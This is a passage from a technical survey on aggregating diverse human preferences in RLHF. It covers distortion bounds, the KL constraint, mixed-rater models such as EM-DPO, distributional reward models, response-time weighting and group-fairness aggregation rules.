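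The near-duplicates discussed earlier caused trouble only when raters chose from more than two responses. Here they cause trouble even when raters compare pairs, because the model pools raters who disagree. Halpern and colleagues describe a requirement from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) that a near-duplicate get nearly the same score as the original and barely change the scores of unrelated responses. Reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can meet this requirement. For example, if all the phrasings of an answer shared the weight of one response, adding phrasings would have no effect. A, B and C would then count equally, so B would always win here. Reweighting therefore makes the result stable but doesn't make it follow the majority. It also requires choosing a measure of how similar two responses are.

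### How much average utility a method can lose

Axioms can show that a method fails, but they don't measure how much utility the raters lose. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method delivers half of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

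In this model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows Bradley–Terry, preferring x to y with probability σ(λ(u_x − u_y)). Raters can have completely different utilities, but they all share the same choice precision λ.

Win rates lose information about how strongly raters care because the logistic curve flattens. With λ at 5, a rater who values x 0.1 more than y picks x 62.2 percent of the time, 12.2 points above an even split. A second rater, for whom the difference is 1, picks x 99.3 percent of the time, 49.3 points above. The second rater cares ten times as much but moves the win rate only about four times as far.

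Suppose 20 percent of raters value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 percent value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special response then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and a slight adjustment to the group sizes makes it exactly half. Every pair now looks like a coin toss, so no method can find the special response, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. As the majority's utilities shrink towards 0, with the group sizes adjusted to match, the ratio approaches

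(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

When there are many possible responses and each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this. If each rater makes several comparisons, a method could in principle learn from the pattern in each person's answers. The bound still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other response.

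Nash learning matches the bound exactly. The proof uses straight lines to bound the logistic curve, which gives

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ λ · (U_x/4 − ℓ·U_y), where ℓ = (σ(λ) − 1/2)/λ,

and U is average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. The right-hand side must therefore be at least 0 when x comes from the Nash policy and y from the best one, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. That is the bound above.

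For RLHF without a KL penalty, the proof uses the inequality twice, because a high Borda count shows only that a response does well against the average opponent. The guarantee is therefore the square of the bound. The true worst case is below that, but when λ is large it is at least about λ, which is twice the worst case for Nash learning.

| λ | Rater picks their worst response over their best | Nash learning's distortion | RLHF's distortion is at most |
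|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent, because their verdicts show less about how strongly they feel. When raters make no mistakes, even the best randomised voting rules can fall short of the best outcome by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of options.

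### Why the KL constraint makes RLHF worse

When the policy must stay close to a reference policy, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with λ. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because it has the same optimal policy in this idealised setting. Gölz and colleagues analyse a fixed limit on the KL divergence and show that the usual KL penalty is equivalent to some such limit.

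Their construction has three responses. The table gives a version with λ at 5.

| | Utility to 97% of raters | Utility to 3% | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Raters prefer A to B 71 percent of the time, but the reward model scores B above A if C is more than about 109 times as common in the data as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from their rare wins against C, and B has slightly more of these because a few raters like it very much.

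Without a KL constraint this mistake would be harmless, because the policy would always produce C, which has the highest score. Now suppose there is a KL limit, and the reference policy produces A and B about equally often and C almost never. Raising C's probability to a useful level would take far more KL divergence than the limit allows, while moving from an even split to B alone takes only log 2. The policy therefore produces B, which gives less than a sixth of A's average utility. In a similar example with λ at 10, average utility is lower by a factor of about 500.

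Nash learning selects A because the competing policies are subject to the same KL limit. None of them can produce C often, so the result depends on the comparison between A and B.

The distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this could affect the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which shows new and highly ranked models more often. The top model on such a leaderboard might not have the highest average utility.

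### When RLHF comes close to the best guarantee

The exponential example requires a response that is very common in the comparisons but almost impossible for the policy to produce. This could happen if a developer tunes a small model on comparisons between a much stronger model's answers. The mismatch is less likely if the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, a case Gölz and colleagues left open.

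*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case for a version of RLHF that clips rewards, limiting scores to a fixed range. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In what the paper calls a representative regime of KL strength, distortion grows in proportion to λB, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, distortion grows only in proportion to λ, as it does for Nash learning, although the constant may be larger.

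Because B is a logarithm, even a large mismatch has a limited effect. If C makes up nearly all the data and the reference policy produces it once in a billion responses, B is about 21. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have different preferences. That is a fair reading of the theory when developers collect comparisons from the model they are about to tune, but the theory is less reassuring when they reuse a public dataset built from other models' responses.

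Losses on real preferences may also be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used held-out ratings to measure utility. Nash learning's distortion averaged 1.28 for the worst-served group of people, and a method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. However, choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among a language model's responses, and the simulated tasters followed Bradley–Terry exactly.

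Distortion also depends on treating 0 as the lowest possible utility. In the example with the special response, adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response would leave all the verdicts unchanged, but the ratio of 0.20 to 0.08 would become 1.20 to 1.08. So a high distortion means a serious loss only if the worst responses are close to worthless. A low distortion guarantees only good average utility, which a policy can achieve while serving a small group badly.

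## Models that represent differences between raters

Developers have to detect disagreement between raters before they can model it. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split 50 to 50 on every pair, as they would if they were all indifferent and chose at random. If every comparison comes from a different anonymous rater, no amount of data can distinguish the divided raters from the indifferent ones.

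The problem also arises when only some raters disagree. Two raters with exactly opposite utilities together split every pair evenly, so replacing them with two indifferent raters changes none of the win rates. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice between two responses can hide ties, so a split may come from lasting differences between raters, hidden ties, or both.

### What extra data reveals

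Several kinds of extra data would distinguish the two populations. The table assumes that raters in the opposed groups always follow their rankings, and that close choices take longer.

| Extra data | Two opposed groups | Indifferent raters |
|---|---|---|
| Second comparison by the same rater | Everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C | Half of those who pick A over B also pick B over C |
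| Best of three | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | One third each |
| Full ranking | Only two of the six orders occur | All six orders are equally common |
| Response time | Quick decisions | Slow decisions |

Noise weakens the contrast. If the two groups follow Luce's rule with strengths of 9 : 3 : 1 and 1 : 3 : 9, raters choose the three options as best 38.5, 23.1 and 38.5 percent of the time.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) analysed raters whose utilities are weighted sums of known features, with weights that vary from person to person. They concluded that the distribution of weights can't be determined if each rater makes only one pairwise comparison, even with infinitely many raters, but that it can be if each rater instead chooses once among three responses.

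Pairwise comparisons can be enough if the developer assumes that there are only two groups of raters. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the win rates for five or more items almost always determine both groups' Bradley–Terry scores and relative sizes. Five items give ten win rates and nine unknowns (four score gaps for each group and one group's share). Four items give six win rates and seven unknowns. The two-group assumption helps because replacing opposed raters with indifferent ones would usually create a third group.

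The theorem has exceptions, including two equally large groups with exactly opposite scores, regardless of the number of items. Groups with nearly opposite scores would probably require a lot of data. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the exact win rate for every pair, but preference datasets usually contain only one verdict per pair.

Full rankings can reveal more groups. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that rankings of ten items determine the scores of up to 24 Plackett–Luce groups in all but exceptional cases.

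These results depend on the choice model assumed for each rater. Choices among three responses can reveal differences between raters if every rater follows Luce's rule. But the shares of 38.5, 23.1 and 38.5 percent could also come from identical raters whose noise is correlated between responses.

### Raters who differ in reliability

The simplest models keep a single set of scores and let raters differ in how accurately they report it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe two versions. In Crowd-BT, rater k reports the verdict of an ordinary Bradley–Terry rater with probability q_k and reverses it otherwise:

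P_k(A beats B) = q_k · σ(Δ) + (1 − q_k) · σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the score gap. With q_k at 0.95 for everyone, this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to allow for random answers. The other version gives each rater their own choice precision:

P_k(A beats B) = σ(λ_k · Δ).

A Crowd-BT rater with q_k at 0.8 picks the worse response about a fifth of the time even when the better one is obvious. A rater with a low λ_k struggles with close pairs but gets obvious ones right. Fitting either model requires several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made each one, but the raters don't have to judge the same pairs.

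Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, proved that when raters differ in precision, estimating each rater's precision gives strictly more accurate scores in large samples than assuming all raters are equally precise. Suppose half the raters are equally precise and the other half answer at random. For pairs of items with similar scores, a pooled model then needs about twice as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy as a model that excludes the random raters.

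Both models can use a rater who is consistently wrong, through a q_k below one half or a negative λ_k. But reversing the sign of every score and every λ_k leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't show which raters are the wrong ones. Hosseini and colleagues assume that most raters are reliable. Their method starts with every score at zero and the same level of trust for every rater, so the majority determines which way the scores first move. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, it recovered the right direction about 99 percent of the time. In four simulated robot-control tasks with adversarial or noisy raters, it learned good behaviour where a standard method that treated all raters as equally reliable failed.

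These models are risky when a minority of raters has different values. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, and the other 40 percent prefer B to A equally often. A wins 58 percent of all comparisons, so a pooled model gives it a lead of 0.32. A model with signed precision can fit the data with a lead of 2.20 by treating the minority as raters who report the opposite of the truth, so that their votes for B count as evidence for A. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A by about 25 under the pooled model and by about 3.5 billion under the signed model. Xie and colleagues intend their model for questions where raters differ in expertise, such as how hard a delivery route is, and distinguish these from questions of individual preference.

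### Raters who differ in what they value

Economists use mixed logit to represent differences in taste. Each person follows Luce's rule with their own utilities, and the population's choice probabilities are the average. If η_k is the share of people in group k and u_ik is the utility of option i to that group, then

P_S(i) = Σ_k η_k · e^(u_ik) / Σ_{j in S} e^(u_jk).

With continuous variation in taste, an integral replaces the sum over groups.

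Mixed logit can reproduce the choices in Debreu's bus example. If half of commuters strongly prefer to drive and half strongly prefer the bus, a second, identical bus takes riders only from the first. The population then violates Luce independence even though each person satisfies it.

Chidambaram and colleagues combined a model of this kind with DPO in a method called EM-DPO. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting unlabelled groups. EM-DPO starts with one copy of the language model for each group and then alternates between two steps.

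The first step estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, based on how well that group's policy predicts the rater's choices. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the first prefers the more detailed answer 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. A rater who picks the detailed answer once has an 80 percent chance of being in the first group. If the rater picks it four times out of five, the odds of being in the first group are 4³, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5 percent.

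The second step updates the groups' sizes and uses DPO to train a separate policy for each group on all raters' comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its rater belongs to that group.

A comparison helps identify a rater's group only if the groups disagree on it. If they disagree on one prompt in ten, a rater needs about 50 comparisons to provide five useful ones. The method also assumes that all groups get the same mix of prompts, which is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts at random but not when users write their own. The developer must choose the number of groups, and each additional group requires another language model unless the policies share parameters. Chidambaram and colleagues report better results from training on choices among three responses than on pairs, in line with their theory.

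An older paper, *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), also assumes that everyone in a group has the same Bradley–Terry scores. A more flexible approach gives every rater a position in a space of tastes, called a rater embedding. The score of a response then depends on both the response and the rater. In the simplest version it is

r_k(x, y) = w_k · f(x, y),

where f lists a response's features and w_k lists rater k's weights on them.

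This works because raters' tastes overlap. Scoring a thousand responses separately for each of ten thousand raters would require estimating ten million numbers, but a model with five features for each response and five weights for each rater has only 55,000. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, developed a more general method that allows each rater's preferences to be a nonlinear function of the features. It needs far fewer comparisons per rater than fitting each rater's scores separately, and it provides margins of error for each rater's ranking.

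The method requires a record of who made each comparison, and it assumes that each user compares randomly chosen pairs from a fixed list of items. Fan and colleagues tested it on viewing data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. They suggest extending it to reward models, where a network would have to compute the features of new responses from their text.

A personalised reward model, unlike a pooled one, can score A above B for one user and B above A for another. In the earlier college-admissions example, it could learn which students want to read about the Pell Grant. But it has no data on a new user's tastes, so it has to start from an average or collect some comparisons from that user.

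### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, doesn't need to know who the raters are. It predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score, to show how much the utility varies with hidden context. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the loss when a rater prefers A to B is

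−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ).

One version is Thurstone's Case III (unequal dispersions and no correlation), in which a network calculates the scale values and dispersions. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utilities, so the distribution can have two peaks.

Hidden context across a dataset can be measured with r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' mean utilities. A low r² suggests that much of the variation comes from factors missing from the model's input. This measure has been tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

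| Training labels | r², mean and standard deviation | r², evenly spaced utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixed data, although neither model was given any information that the labels followed two standards. The two versions give very different values for the same data, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure.

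To make the reward model cautious, the researchers then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted utilities instead of the mean. For example, a harmful answer might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, because it is good by one standard and bad by the other. A refusal might have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher 1st percentile, about −1.7 compared with −7.0.

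The table compares these scores with those of a standard reward model on the 187 pairs of jailbreak responses described earlier. All the models learned from both kinds of label.

| Model and score | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
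| Evenly spaced utilities, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced utilities, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did when scored by the mean, so modelling the spread didn't help by itself. Cautious scoring reduced the rate in both. One version fell to 20.3 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for the standard model, but that is a difference of only nine pairs and could be chance. The other fell to 13.4 percent, a difference of 22 pairs, which is more convincing.

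With this method, the data still can't distinguish a pair that divides raters from a pair to which they are indifferent, which is the problem described at the start of this section. If A and B have equal mean utilities, the formula predicts an even split whatever the standard deviations are. The model also treats the two responses' utilities as independent, so it has the same problem with flawed copies that Case V and Bradley–Terry have.

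Cautious scoring also isn't always desirable. In the Pell Grant example, the utility of mentioning the grant has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4 across students, so a model that assumes a normal distribution puts the 1st percentile at about −9, although nobody loses more than 1. The model with evenly spaced utilities could put it at −1, still worse than the 0 for saying nothing. The scoring rule that blocks jailbreaks would therefore also remove information that poorer students need.

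### Response times

*The Sign Estimator* argues that standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Echenique and colleagues propose correcting this by measuring how quickly raters choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for the two responses accumulates as a random walk. The walk's drift rate v is the difference between the responses' utilities to the rater. The rater chooses one response if the walk reaches b first and the other if it reaches −b first. A higher threshold b makes the rater slower and more accurate.

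Without the response times, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry, since the probability of choosing the first response is σ(2bv). The choice precision λ defined earlier is 2b. The average response time is (b/v) · tanh(bv), or b² when v is 0. The table shows the choice probability and the average response time, in arbitrary units, for b = 1.

| Utility difference | Rater picks the better response | Average time |
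|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.10 |

Once the utility difference reaches 3, the choice is nearly certain and reveals little more about the strength of the preference, but decision time continues to fall. Decision times can also help distinguish opposed groups from indifferent raters. If half the raters have a utility difference of 3 in favour of A and half have the same difference in favour of C, the votes split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent, but the raters decide three times as fast.

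Echenique and colleagues convert each response time into a weight and average the weighted votes, counting a vote for the first response as positive and a vote for the second as negative. With b at 1, a vote cast after 0.1 units of time has a weight of about 9, compared with about 1 after 0.5 units and about 0.15 after 1 unit. They prove that the expected value of this average equals the average utility difference, no matter how utilities vary between raters, and that no other smooth weighting has this property.

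The weights depend on b, which the researchers estimate mainly from the fastest responses. As the data grows, the estimates of b and average utility converge to their true values, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. When utilities are weighted sums of known features, the method can therefore find the response with the highest average utility, so its distortion falls to 1. Gölz and colleagues had proved this impossible with choices alone.

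In simulations, the Bradley–Terry estimate stopped improving as the data grew, while the new method's error kept shrinking. The researchers also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and $10 later. They estimated each person's weights on money and delay, averaged them, and tested how well each method recovered the direction of this average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the new method was off by about 4 degrees and Bradley–Terry by about 6.5. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but Bradley–Terry was already close, and the task is much simpler than judging two long answers.

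Preference datasets for language models don't normally include response times, although they would be easy to record. They would also be harder to interpret, because raters spend much of their time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time not spent on the decision, but reading time varies with response length and the rater's reading speed.

The main theory also assumes that every rater has the same threshold, b. A careful rater with a threshold of 2 and a utility difference of 1 takes 1.93 units of time on average, nearly twice as long as an indifferent rater with a threshold of 1. The method would therefore underestimate the strength of the careful rater's preference. Raters who knew how the method worked could also gain influence by answering quickly.

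### One policy for several groups

If every group can have its own policy, knowing each group's utilities is enough. A developer who releases one policy for everyone must also decide how to weigh the groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies the goal of maximizing average utility. Even a little information about raters helps, and complete feedback from each type of user makes it possible to learn the best policy. But even then, no loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can both reach the best policy and use data efficiently.

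Other methods aim to protect the group that does worst. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues proposed max-min RLHF, which learns a reward model for each group and tunes the policy to maximise the lowest group's reward. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, max-min RLHF assigns each rater to a single group, whereas EM-DPO gives each rater a probability of belonging to each group. Their aggregation method minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the utility a group loses compared with its own best policy. It trains a policy on all the groups, measures each group's regret, gives more weight to the groups with higher regret and repeats.

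Suppose group 1 contains 80 percent of users and group 2 the rest, and a policy must always give the same response.

| | Utility to group 1 | Utility to group 2 | Average | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 6 |

Maximising average utility selects A, max-min selects C, and minimising the largest regret selects B. Max-min selects C because group 2 gets less than group 1 from every response, so only group 2's utilities matter. Moving from B to C raises group 2's utility by one point but lowers group 1's by five. Max-min and minimising the largest regret ignore group sizes, so their choices would be the same if group 2 had 1 percent of users, or if it were a cluster of careless raters that the algorithm had misclassified as a group with distinct tastes.

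Comparisons alone don't provide all the information these rules require. Adding 5 to each of group 2's utilities wouldn't change its choices, but max-min would then pick B instead of C. Fan and colleagues set each user's average score to zero, which doesn't affect rankings by average utility but could change the max-min result.

Regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences in utility, but the differences estimated from comparisons are scaled by the group's choice precision. If group 2 answered less consistently, so that its estimated differences shrank to a quarter of their size, its regret under A would fall from 3 to 0.75. A would then have the smallest maximum regret, and the developer would switch from B to A even though nobody's values had changed.
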